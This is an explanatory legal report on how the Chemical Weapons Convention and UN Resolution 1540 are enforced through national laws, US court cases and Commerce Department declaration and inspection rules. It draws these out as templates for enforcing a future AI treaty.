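# Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Laws and UN Resolution 1540 as Templates for Enforcing an AI Treaty

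## How does a treaty ban become law for companies and individuals?

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force in April 1997, and now has 193 members, called States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it from The Hague. Only states join the Convention, and it does not itself set punishments for companies or individuals. Each State Party must do that through implementing legislation, meaning the national laws and regulations that make a treaty's rules binding on people and companies. In 2004 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1540, ordered every UN member to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, whether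 or not it had joined the relevant treaties.

Drafters of treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) look to this model because they face a similar problem. AI has ordinary commercial and research uses as well as uses a treaty might forbid, and private companies build most of it. Each government would have to enforce any agreed ban domestically against its own companies.

### Why a promise between states makes nobody a criminal

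Brenholt Chemicals, an invented firm, has one plant in a State Party, where it fills cylinders with a toxic gas for waterworks and makes a few ingredients for inks and plastics. Its sales manager learns that a militia wants to release the gas in a town, and sells the militia forty cylinders anyway. If people die, prosecutors can use ordinary homicide law. But if the police find the cylinders before the gas is released, prosecutors need an offence that covers the sale or the possession, and the Convention does not contain one.

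In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Convention creates obligations only for States Parties and yields no enforceable federal law until Congress passes a statute. The OPCW's Director-General had taken the same view for all member states in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), writing that the Convention "is not self-executing", which means that courts cannot apply it without further legislation.

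Legal systems differ on this, however. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) distinguishes monist from dualist states. In a monist state, national and international law form one system, and the Convention prevails over a conflicting statute. Such a state may not need a separate act if its penal code and customs rules already cover the Convention's requirements. In a dualist state, international law governs only relations between states, so the treaty doesn't bind Brenholt until the legislature passes a law to implement it.

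Some states fall between the two. In the United States, certain treaties take direct effect in civil matters, but a treaty generally cannot create a federal crime (Dodge 2013, *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*). The federal government tried once, in 1793, to prosecute someone for violating American treaties without a statute making it a crime. The prosecution of the defendant, Henfield, failed, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act the following year. Two readers of Dodge's post objected that the Supreme Court has never settled whether a treaty can create a federal crime. Other countries do apply treaties directly in criminal cases, and Dodge notes that some have done so with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

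Even where the Convention applies directly, it sets no prison terms or fines and does not specify whether an offender must have acted knowingly or only carelessly. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a set of illustrative sample clauses, leaves blanks in its penal clauses for the level of intent, the length of imprisonment and the size of the fine. A monist state whose penal code already fills those blanks does not need a new act. Without such provisions, a judge would have to invent the sentence, but long-standing principles of criminal law forbid punishing people for an act that was not punishable when they did it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one then in force.

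A state without a proper offence also weakens other countries' prosecutions, as well as its own. If Brenholt's sales manager flees to such a state, extradition may fail, because it often depends on double criminality, the rule that the act must be an offence in both states.

### From the ban on states to duties on persons

Four of the Convention's articles lead to those offences. Article I contains the ban. Besides the promises already described, it forbids states to make military preparations to use chemical weapons, to use riot control agents as a method of warfare, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the Convention prohibits.

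Article II defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It makes Brenholt's gas lawful at the waterworks but a chemical weapon in the militia's shed. A waterworks that hoarded a hundred times what it could ever use would also have to justify the quantity. Munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical attack also count as chemical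 weapons. Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has yet invented, which is why Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, insists that national laws must adopt it in full.

Purpose is hard to see from outside, though, because forty cylinders look the same whoever ordered them. Article VI therefore requires each State Party to control civilian chemistry so that toxic chemicals and precursors within its jurisdiction are used only for permitted purposes. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, an organisation that helps governments draft these laws, notes that Article VI also requires states to do this without hampering economic and technological development. Because officials cannot watch every chemical equally closely, the Convention has three lists, called schedules, that set how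 strict the rules are for declaring, inspecting and trading the chemicals on them. The table combines the criteria in a United Nations summary with rules from the OPCW kit and from the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators.

| | Which chemicals | Trade with states outside the Convention | Duties on plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use; developed or used mainly as weapons | None | Production only in a licensed facility, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
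| Schedule 2 | Usable for making weapons; some legitimate uses; no large commercial production | None, apart from exemptions in regulations | Sites that produce, process or consume them above set thresholds file declarations |
| Schedule 3 | Usable for making weapons; significant legitimate uses; large commercial production | Exports need an end-use certificate from the receiving government, apart from exemptions | Sites that produce them above set thresholds file declarations |

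The schedules set how intensively chemicals are checked, and a legislature that treated them as the list of banned substances would get the law badly wrong. Brenholt's gas is on no schedule, but it is still a chemical weapon once it goes to the militia. Sims points out that police and prosecutors must be able to act against unscheduled chemicals like this one.

Article VII then extends the ban to "natural and legal persons" (people, and bodies such as companies). According to its text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each State Party must prohibit them from doing anything the Convention prohibits states from doing, and must enact penal legislation against such acts. This duty applies in the state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction. According to the 1998 OPCW note, penal legislation may carry criminal or administrative sanctions, so a state can reserve prison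 for serious violations and fine a company for a minor one.

Legislatures may go further than the Convention's text. A model law that the OPCW's preparatory commission circulated in 1996 added "own" and "possess" to the list of forbidden acts out of concern about terrorist attacks. Those words would cover the militiaman with the cylinders in his shed. In Britain, after a public debate, Parliament included a section in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applying it to people in the public service of the Crown just as it applies to everyone else. Sims argued for such a clause so that no defence scientist, soldier or minister could plead government service as an excuse.

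A State Party must also extend its penal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, and give other States Parties legal assistance. It must set up or designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other governments. According to the explanatory statement to India's implementing bill, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, India's National Authority is responsible for collecting data from industry, checking declarations for accuracy, coordinating OPCW inspections and protecting confidential information. Each State Party must also inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed. If a government does not do so, the OPCW has no formal knowledge of whether Brenholt's sale would be a crime there.

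Few arms treaties spell this out in as much detail as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable provision and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar but less detailed one. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, describes the result as a division of labour between national agencies and the international body. Roughly, national agencies police firms, and the OPCW checks on states.

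### What goes unpunished when a measure is missing

The phrase "necessary measures" in Article VII is vague, and for years the OPCW assessed states against criteria that it came to regard as obsolete. In 2013 the States Parties agreed on a new list of seven "initial measures". The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) sets these out as the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants it must declare. Each measure closes a gap that Brenholt, or someone who works there, could otherwise exploit.

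1. Definitions. The law needs the Convention's meanings of chemical weapon, toxic chemical, precursor and permitted purpose. Suppose the statute bans "chemical weapons" and leaves it at that. The sales manager's lawyer will argue that the words mean shells and bombs, and that a cylinder with a waterworks label on it is neither. Some states put the ban in a general penal code that has no room for definitions, and rely on a clause giving treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law.

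2. A control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports. Brenholt ships a Schedule 3 chemical to a broker in a state outside the Convention and never asks for an end-use certificate. Without export rules this is an ordinary sale, and a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at Brenholt knew of a plan to make weapons. Under the control regime the missing certificate is enough.

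3. Prohibitions. Article I forbids the sale of the cylinders only if a state makes it. A national law has to forbid it to "any person", and must also forbid assistance, or the freight agent who knowingly arranged the delivery will walk free even if the sales manager does not.

4. Penalties. These can go missing even when the prohibitions are there. In the OPCW kit the prohibitions and the punishments stand in separate chapters, and a legislature could pass one without the other. A court could then find the sale unlawful and have no sentence to impose.

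5. Reach to nationals abroad. A Brenholt engineer takes unpaid leave and helps an armed group in another country to set up a production line. When she comes home, her own state can prosecute her only if its law expressly covers what its citizens do elsewhere. The Convention demands this for natural persons only. It does not oblige the home state to punish Brenholt itself for what a foreign subsidiary does, and that task falls to the country where the subsidiary operates. Sweden went well beyond the minimum and gave its courts jurisdiction over these crimes wherever they happen and whatever the offender's nationality.

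6. A legal basis for regulations. Acts of parliament seldom contain the thresholds, forms and deadlines that a reporting system runs on, and ministries supply them later. If the act gives the ministry no power to do so, Brenholt can decline to fill in the form, and a court may well agree that it was entitled to.

7. A National Authority. No offence disappears if this office does not exist. But then no official has the job of collecting Brenholt's transfer reports or noticing that one has not arrived, and a breach that nobody notices goes unpunished like the others.

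That may be enough for a country with little or no chemical industry. Brenholt's country needs more, because the plant also uses a Schedule 2 chemical in its inks, in quantities above the declaration threshold. States with plants like this must adopt additional measures, depending on their industry. These include licensing any facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals and requiring firms to declare their plants at the outset and their activities every year. The duty to declare also covers some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The law must also give OPCW inspectors access to the relevant sites, require staff there to help them, and protect the information that firms hand over.

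With only the seven initial measures in force, Brenholt would have to report its exports of the Schedule 2 chemical but not how much it consumed at home. A diversion of a few tonnes inside the plant would not appear in any government file. If inspectors came, the plant manager could refuse them entry without breaking any law, and the state would be in breach of the Convention for a refusal it had no power to punish.

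The additional measure on confidentiality protects the firm. To check Brenholt's declarations, officials have to see details of its processes that a competitor would pay for. Without a secrecy offence, an official who sold those details might face nothing worse than dismissal. The 1998 OPCW note raised the same concern about the organisation's own inspectors. An inspector who leaked a firm's secrets might well do so outside their home country, and most states had not yet extended the relevant penal law to their nationals abroad.

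## How did the United States make the ban a crime, and how have courts read it?

The United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997 but did not make violations of its ban federal offences until October 1998. On 23 May 1997, the Senate unanimously passed S. 610, which set criminal and civil penalties and gave the government authority to enforce the Convention at home (Congressional Research Service, 2001), but the bill then stalled. Another bill, before Congress in January 1998, combined implementation of the Convention with sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile programme (Congress, 1998). The text of S. 610 became law on 21 October 1998 as the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), one division of an omnibus spending act.

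Congress put the text into the spending act unamended, so the House and Senate never held a conference where critics might have pressed for changes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the critics feared that other countries would adopt similar provisions, weakening the Convention. Some suggested a new bill in the next Congress.

Part of the delay comes from how the US Constitution divides power over treaties. The President and two thirds of the senators present can make a treaty, but they cannot give a treaty of this kind domestic effect without the House of Representatives, as Justice Scalia pointed out in *Bond v. United States*.

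The Act authorised the government to require declarations from private firms and to inspect them, but industry could not start reporting until regulations set the forms and thresholds. In June 1999, President Clinton issued an executive order telling agencies to write those regulations. The Departments of State and Commerce published drafts on 21 July and allowed thirty days for comment, according to the Department of State (1999). The State Department's rule took effect on 30 December 1999, and Commerce's industry regulations appeared in the Federal Register (1999) on the same day, 32 months after the Convention entered into force.

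The first industry declarations had been due in July 1997, so the American ones were at least 29 months late. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the OPCW had expected them sooner and had scheduled inspections of American chemical plants for 1999. When it could not carry these out, it moved some of them to other countries, and other States Parties resented the effect on their own industries. Firms in states that had passed their laws on time were inspected in place of their American competitors.

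### The offence, element by element

Section 229 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, defines the crime, and sections 229A to 229F supply the penalties and definitions. *Chemical Weapons*, the relevant chapter of the United States Code (2011), makes it unlawful for any person "knowingly" to do any of eleven things with a chemical weapon. Seven come from the Convention's own ban on states: developing, producing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using. Congress added receiving, owning, possessing and threatening to use. The section also makes it a crime to assist or induce someone else to do any of these things, or to attempt or conspire to do them. It does not include the Convention's ban on "encouraging" others. The official United States Code text of September 2025 records no amendment to section 229 since 1998.

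"Person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, public institutions, American states and foreign governments. If Brenholt were an American firm, prosecutors could charge the company as well as its sales manager. The Convention leaves the required mental state to national law. This section uses the word "knowingly", so carelessness alone is not a crime under it.

The definition of a chemical weapon follows the Convention's general purpose criterion almost word for word. The chapter mentions the Convention's schedules only as lists of chemicals picked out for verification, and they do not limit the offence.

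The permitted purposes largely match the Convention's too. The Act's list of peaceful purposes ends with the catch-all "or other activity", and its law enforcement purposes expressly include domestic riot control and executions. The Act also permits military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxic effects.

A separate clause protects individual self-defence devices such as pepper spray, which is meant to incapacitate people temporarily. Without the clause, a court would have had to decide whether spraying an attacker is a peaceful purpose.

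The definition leaves open whose intention matters. Brenholt's sales manager wants only money, while the militia wants to gas a town. A prosecutor could avoid that question by charging the manager with assisting the militia, because the section forbids knowingly helping another person "in any way" to acquire or possess a chemical weapon.

The exemptions for officials are narrow. A federal agency, or a person with lawful authority, may hold, transfer or receive a chemical weapon pending its destruction, but the exemption does not cover developing, producing or using one. This allowed the government to keep its old stockpile until it could destroy it. In an emergency, an otherwise blameless bystander may also handle a weapon to seize or destroy it.

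The offence covers more conduct abroad than the Convention requires. American courts have jurisdiction over acts in the United States and acts by American nationals anywhere, which meets the treaty's minimum. They also have jurisdiction when anyone, including a foreigner, attacks an American national abroad with a chemical weapon, or attacks property that the federal government owns, leases or uses, wherever it is.

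The penalties and other remedies go well beyond prison:

| Consequence | When it applies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or fine | Any violation | "Any term of years", a fine, or both |
| Death or life imprisonment | The offender's act kills another person | No lesser sentence in the text |
| Civil penalty | The Attorney General sues and proves the violation on the balance of probabilities | Up to $100,000 for each violation |
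| Forfeiture | After a criminal conviction | The offender's property, the proceeds, and anything used in the crime |
| Costs | After a criminal conviction | What the government spent on seizing, storing and destroying the material |
| Injunction | The government brings a civil action | Can stop preparation and solicitation as well as the offence itself |
| Loss of export rights | The President finds a violation after notice and a hearing | Suspension or revocation |

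For a company, the table's lower rows may matter more than the first. The forfeiture clause covers any property "owned, possessed, or used by a person involved in the offense", which could include Brenholt's plant. A judge can freeze property before an indictment, without hearing the owner, if there is probable cause to expect forfeiture and someone's life or health is in immediate danger. The owner has a defence against forfeiture if the property serves a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

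The civil remedies also require less evidence than a prosecution. However, the injunction clause, which allows orders against conduct "prohibited under section 229 or 229C", cites section 229C by mistake. That section exempts pepper spray from the ban.

### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist from Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her husband was the father. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and used Amazon to order a vial of potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs. Either can kill in a high enough dose, but nobody disputed that Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash.

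Over about seven months, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, the mailbox and the door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water. She repeatedly called the local police, who told her to try the post office but did nothing else. Postal inspectors put up cameras, which recorded Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car.

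Federal prosecutors charged her with two counts of mail theft and, under section 229, two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal. The trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Department of Justice argued that Bond had knowingly used toxic chemicals, that hurting Haynes was not a "peaceful purpose", and that the statute's plain text allowed no other reading. Bond's lawyers replied that "peaceful" had to mean "not warlike", and that her conduct, however bad, was not an act of war. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with the government but acknowledged that, on this reading, every kitchen cupboard in the country might hold chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2013) reports that one of the Third Circuit judges wrote separately about the section's "shockingly broad definitions".

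In June 2014 all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but they split six to three on the reason. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, presumed that a federal statute does not take over local crime unless Congress has clearly indicated that intent, because criminal law in the United States is mainly handled by the states.

He then needed an ambiguity in section 229 for the presumption to resolve, and he found it in the gap between the term "chemical weapon" and its definition. The definition was so broad that it covered things nobody would call a chemical weapon, the penalties were severe, and a treaty about warfare and terrorism did not seem to require such breadth. So he turned to the term's ordinary meaning, which he thought depends on both the chemical and the circumstances of its use. On that reading, Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone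 used them to poison a city's water supply, but not when she smeared them on a door knob out of jealousy.

Roberts tested the government's reading on a parent who, tired of children who will not clean the goldfish tank, considers poisoning the fish with a few drops of vinegar. The definition covers harm to animals, and killing pets is not a peaceful purpose, so on that reading the parent possesses a chemical weapon. The government answered that Bond's chemicals were specialised and highly toxic, and that the Court did not need to decide about vinegar. Roberts still thought the conclusion about the parent was inescapable. He added that Pennsylvania's existing laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment would likely cover what Bond did.

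Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the Act plainly covered Bond because she had possessed and used chemicals that can cause death or permanent harm, and she had no permitted purpose. He argued that a term's ordinary meaning can help when its definition is unclear but cannot override a clear definition, or there would be little point in writing one. He thought the majority had declared the text ambiguous because it disliked the consequences of applying it.

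Scalia also warned that the ruling would deny people fair notice of what the law forbids, which a criminal statute must give. After *Bond*, guilt would depend on whether an ordinary person would associate a particular chemical, used in particular circumstances, with chemical warfare. Detergent under the sink was apparently safe, but it was unclear whether putting it in a neighbourhood water fountain would be a crime. He concluded that the law, which had been merely broad, was now "broad and unintelligible".

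On the wording alone, Scalia's reading is stronger. A commentator at Marquette University Law School found it persuasive, reasoning that even if Congress must speak clearly to reach local crime, its broad definition did so. But under that reading the statute would still cover the parent with the vinegar. Scalia would have freed Bond only by striking the law down as applied to her, because he and Thomas believed the power to make treaties does not let Congress punish a local crime like hers. The majority left that constitutional question open, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has since held the section constitutional.

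The majority also declined to interpret the Convention, so *Bond* did not narrow the United States' obligations to other States Parties. Roberts noted that the treaty allows either federal or state authorities to enforce it. If the treaty covers assaults like Bond's, the United States now relies on state assault laws such as Pennsylvania's to meet that obligation.

### What prosecutors use the offence for

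Todd Fries ran a driveway-resurfacing business in Tucson, Arizona. Myles and Karen Levine were unhappy with his work and stopped payment on a $200 cheque. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, published on FindLaw as *United States of America v. Todd Russell Fries*, describes his revenge. In November 2008 somebody covered the Levines' driveway with motor oil, paint and dead animals, and painted swastikas on their house. They then moved to a gated community.

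In August 2009 they woke to find their front door, windows and garage sealed with expanding foam, and buckets of a chlorine compound smoking in front of the garage and on the back porch. A fire chief estimated that the cloud was about 1,000 feet long and 100 feet high. Deputies in gas masks evacuated the neighbourhood, and several people, including some rescuers, had burning eyes and throats. Two days later Fries called the FBI, imitating a woman's voice, and blamed an invented cousin.

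A jury convicted Fries in October 2012, and in March 2013 a judge sentenced him to 151 months, more than twelve years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, in *Tucson Businessman Sentenced To 151 Months For Unlawful Possession And Use* (2013). The Ninth Circuit decided his appeal after *Bond* and rejected his argument that his crime was also a local one. The Supreme Court had mentioned his case in *Bond* as the kind of prosecution it did not mean to disturb, and his gas cloud had emptied a neighbourhood, while Bond's victim suffered only a minor thumb injury.

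Fries also argued that the Act did not cover an attack on a private house, because only one of its four jurisdictional grounds mentions property, and that ground is limited to federal property. The court replied that the grounds are alternatives, so an act inside the United States is enough.

Fries's motive was as petty as Bond's, and his conduct was just as unrelated to war. The two cases differed in how dangerous the chemicals were as each defendant used them, and in how many people they put at risk. In effect, the courts have added a threshold of seriousness that Congress did not write into the law.

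Other appeals suggest that *Bond* will help few defendants who had dangerous substances. In January 2015 the Second Circuit upheld convictions for using and possessing a chemical weapon and for tampering with consumer products, and held that section 229 still covered the defendant's conduct (*US v. Kimber* (2015), summarised by FindLaw). The Sixth Circuit rejected the same defence under the separate statute on biological weapons in *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), summarised by Justia. The defendant had kept weaponised ricin, a poison, in a can at home. He told FBI agents that he had thought of using it in an elaborate suicide, to threaten a cousin or to kill his stepfather. These plans were about as domestic as Bond's, but ricin is far deadlier than what she spread on the door knob.

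Prosecutors had seldom used section 229 before *Bond*. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2012) listed the earlier cases, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted only "a handful", most involving terrorist plots or substances that could badly hurt many people. In practice, prosecutors use the offence as a serious charge against individuals who obtain something very dangerous. None of *Bond*, *Fries* and *Kimber* was a case against a manufacturer like Brenholt that sells to the wrong customer, though the forfeiture and export penalties seem well suited to such a company.

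### Purpose or list?

Congress could have made it a crime to possess the chemicals on a list. That offence would be easy to understand and fairly easy to prove. A firm could check the list to see whether the law applied to it, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the substance was, but not what anyone meant to do with it. The parent with the vinegar would not be breaking the law. But chlorine is on none of the Convention's schedules, so a list copied from them would not have covered Fries's buckets or Brenholt's cylinders.

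Defining the offence by purpose closes that gap, but *Bond* shows that it can also cover trivial acts along with terrible ones. Many kitchen products can hurt someone, so whether using one is a crime comes to depend on the user's state of mind. The government had generally shown restraint, but that gave people little protection, since it still brought the *Bond* prosecution. Courts can narrow such an offence, but they do it years later and one case at a time, and until then people have to guess what it covers.

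A legislature can set more of these limits in the statute itself, as Congress did for pepper spray. Congress could also have included the threshold that judges later supplied, a risk of death or serious injury to several people, and left lesser poisonings to ordinary assault law. If it wanted the federal offence to cover purely local acts, *Bond* suggests that it should have said so expressly.

Drafters of an AI offence would face much the same choice. A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation works like a list. Investigators can measure the computation without asking what the developer intended, but a developer who builds an equally capable model with less computation commits no crime. A ban on building AI "for harmful purposes" would cover that developer but, read literally, would also cover a teenager who trains a small model to insult a classmate.

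## How do reporting duties and inspection powers reach private sites?

A criminal ban does little if officials don't know which plants handle dangerous chemicals. Governments learn this mainly from declarations the plants file, and OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants to check what they declared. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for private industry under Parts 710 to 729 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Most of the current text comes from BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), which revised the original rules.

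Suppose Brenholt's plant is in Ohio. The Schedule 2 chemical in its inks is thiodiglycol, a solvent and mustard gas precursor. The plant blended twelve tonnes of it last year.

### What the plant has to declare

The duty to declare depends on quantity. Under BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a site must file a declaration if any one plant on it produced, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the last three calendar years, or is expected to do so in the next. Processing a chemical means putting it through a physical step such as blending, and consuming it means converting it into another chemical. The threshold for thiodiglycol is one tonne, so Brenholt has to file.

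Whether a plant must file a declaration depends partly on how quantities are counted. Each activity counts separately, so a plant that produced 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumed 300 would have nothing to declare, although the total exceeds the one-tonne threshold. In a mixture, thiodiglycol counts only if it makes up at least 30 per cent, so if Brenholt bought its supply already diluted to 25 per cent, it could blend any amount without filing a declaration. One of the regulators' worked examples on exports gives the threshold for amiton, a highly toxic Schedule 2 chemical, as one kilogram, but the rule it illustrates sets it at 100 kilograms.

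The thresholds rise as the chemicals become more common in ordinary industry:

| | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Longest routine inspection | Most inspections per site each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams produced, counting all Schedule 1 chemicals together | The same 100 grams | Set in an agreement for each site | Set by the OPCW |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg of BZ (an incapacitating agent); 100 kg of amiton or PFIB (a toxic gas); 1 tonne of any other | Ten times the declaration threshold | 96 hours | Two |
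| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of any one chemical produced | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | Two |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes produced in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total | 24 hours | Two |

BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* requires a new facility to declare itself at least 200 days before it begins making more than 100 grams of them a year. The facility then counts as approved unless BIS objects within 30 days. Private plants may not make these chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A firm that wants to import or export almost any amount must tell BIS 45 days ahead, because the United States must give the OPCW 30 days' notice of each shipment.

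The rules for bulk chemicals require much less. A Schedule 3 producer reports only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, according to *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The last row of the table covers plants that make no listed chemical but have equipment that might be able to make one. BIS's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, and excludes polymers, refinery products and anything made by a biological process. This category may also cover Brenholt's ingredients for plastics, if it makes more than 200 tonnes of them.

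None of these categories covers the cylinders. Waterworks commonly use chlorine, which contains no carbon and so falls outside even the last row of the table. Brenholt can fill any number of cylinders without declaring one to BIS, and its declarations would give officials no sign of the sale to the militia.

### From Ohio to The Hague

Brenholt must declare by 28 February what it did in the previous year. It fills in a certification form, four forms covering the site, the plant and the chemical, and a cover form for attachments, and it rounds the amount of thiodiglycol to the nearest ten kilograms. By 3 September it must file another declaration for the year ahead. If it later decides to process at least 20 per cent more than it forecast, it must tell BIS 15 days before it starts.

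The United States submits its declaration to the OPCW within the first 90 days of the year, which gives BIS about a month to compile the firms' figures. Trading companies and undeclared sites also report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals, but BIS adds those figures into a national total and does not pass company details to the OPCW. If a firm sends in a declaration it was not required to file, BIS returns it and keeps no copy.

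The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit. At twelve tonnes, Brenholt is above the ten-tonne inspection threshold, and as a new Schedule 2 site it should expect its initial inspection within a year of declaring. If it had blended nine tonnes, it would have filed the same forms but faced no routine inspection for its inks. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the first team also gathers the information the OPCW needs to decide how often to return. The OPCW considers how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site usually stores, and how easily someone could convert the plant to make toxic chemicals and fill containers with them.

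A less sensitive plant is unlikely to be inspected. The United States accepts at most 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites combined.

### Four days at the plant

The OPCW must notify the US National Authority at least 48 hours before its team reaches a Schedule 2 site. The National Authority must then send written notice to the owner and the operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the reason for choosing the site. If officials cannot reach anyone, BIS or the FBI may post the notice at the plant.

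BIS sends its own message asking whether Brenholt consents and whether it wants help. An advance team of officials can arrive a day or two after the OPCW's notification to help the plant prepare, free of charge.

BIS leads the American host team that escorts the inspectors. If the inspectors ask to see a building or a document and Brenholt objects, the head of the host team decides whether the request is reasonable. The team also controls access to technology covered by American arms export rules, which nobody may show to the inspectors without the government's permission.

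The visit opens with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's layout, processes and safety rules. The inspection can then last up to 96 hours. Inspectors walk through the parts of the plant that handle thiodiglycol, which can include storage tanks, feed lines, reaction vessels, laboratories, the first-aid room and the waste treatment area. They may take photographs and interview staff. They may look at other parts of the site only to clear up an ambiguity that arises during the inspection.

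Much of the inspectors' work is checking records. Brenholt has to produce the records behind its declaration, going back to the start of the previous calendar year, and all records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site. The inspectors can use these to work out whether the twelve tonnes went into ink. A previous owner that kept the files when it sold the plant has to hand them over.

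Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, quantities that do not match the declaration, and signs that someone has diverted the declared chemical to a forbidden use. They would have little reason to check the chlorine records, so they could miss that a sales manager had sold forty cylinders to a militia.

Inspectors may also ask for samples, which the owner must provide within the limits of the Convention, the Act and State Department rules. Laboratories may test the samples only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the plant's representative has discussed a wider test and the parties have agreed to it. The test would therefore detect a trace of nerve agent, but the inspectors should not use the sample to work out Brenholt's ink recipe.

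Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their written preliminary findings with the host team and the plant's staff. When the OPCW's final report arrives, BIS sends Brenholt a copy and gives it at least seven working days to comment. If the report shows that the declaration was wrong, Brenholt has 45 days from BIS's follow-up letter to correct it. The firm must also tell BIS within 90 days what the inspection cost it.

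### How the rules protect trade secrets

Several of these steps protect the firm's secrets by limiting the information collected. Schedule 3 producers report ranges, the forms omit the exact purification steps, and the tests on samples are narrow. A site can also have a facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW, which sets that site's inspection procedure in advance. Schedule 2 sites normally get one, and owners of the less sensitive plants can ask for one. Brenholt may comment on the draft and, as far as the Convention allows, observe the negotiations.

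The 1998 Act protects confidential business information that reaches the government by exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act, which competitors could otherwise use to request it, and by making it a crime for officials to disclose it without authority. There are exceptions, such as for sending declarations to the OPCW.

### When the owner refuses

Brenholt may refuse the inspection. If it has not agreed within four hours of receiving the notice, BIS will seek an administrative warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, but an administrative warrant does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. The government needs to show that the law provides for such inspections and that it picked the site by neutral criteria, and the declaration provides most of the evidence for this. If the National Authority uses its full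 six hours and Brenholt its full four, BIS still has about 38 hours to get the warrant before the inspectors reach the site.

In a challenge inspection, one State Party suspects another of a breach and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular site. The site may never have been declared, so only this kind of inspection could go directly to Brenholt's cylinders. According to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW need give only 12 hours' notice before its team lands in the United States, and the inspection can last 84 hours. The owner again has four hours to consent. If the owner refuses, BIS helps the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause based on sworn evidence.

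However, the accusation comes from another country, and the evidence may too. The notice to the owner must include any appropriate evidence or reasons the requesting state has given. A foreign government with a good intelligence source may be unwilling to reveal enough to satisfy an American judge. The United States would then be obliged to give the OPCW access to a site that its own officers could not lawfully enter.

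The Convention's verification annex lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives access in a challenge inspection, but not to hide a breach. The warrant requirement is therefore compatible with the treaty's text, but nobody knows how it would work in a real challenge inspection. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, confirms that no State Party has ever requested one, though the organisation still holds exercises to practise them. States can also take the milder step of asking for clarification. If BIS sends an American firm a written request as a result, the firm has five working days to answer.

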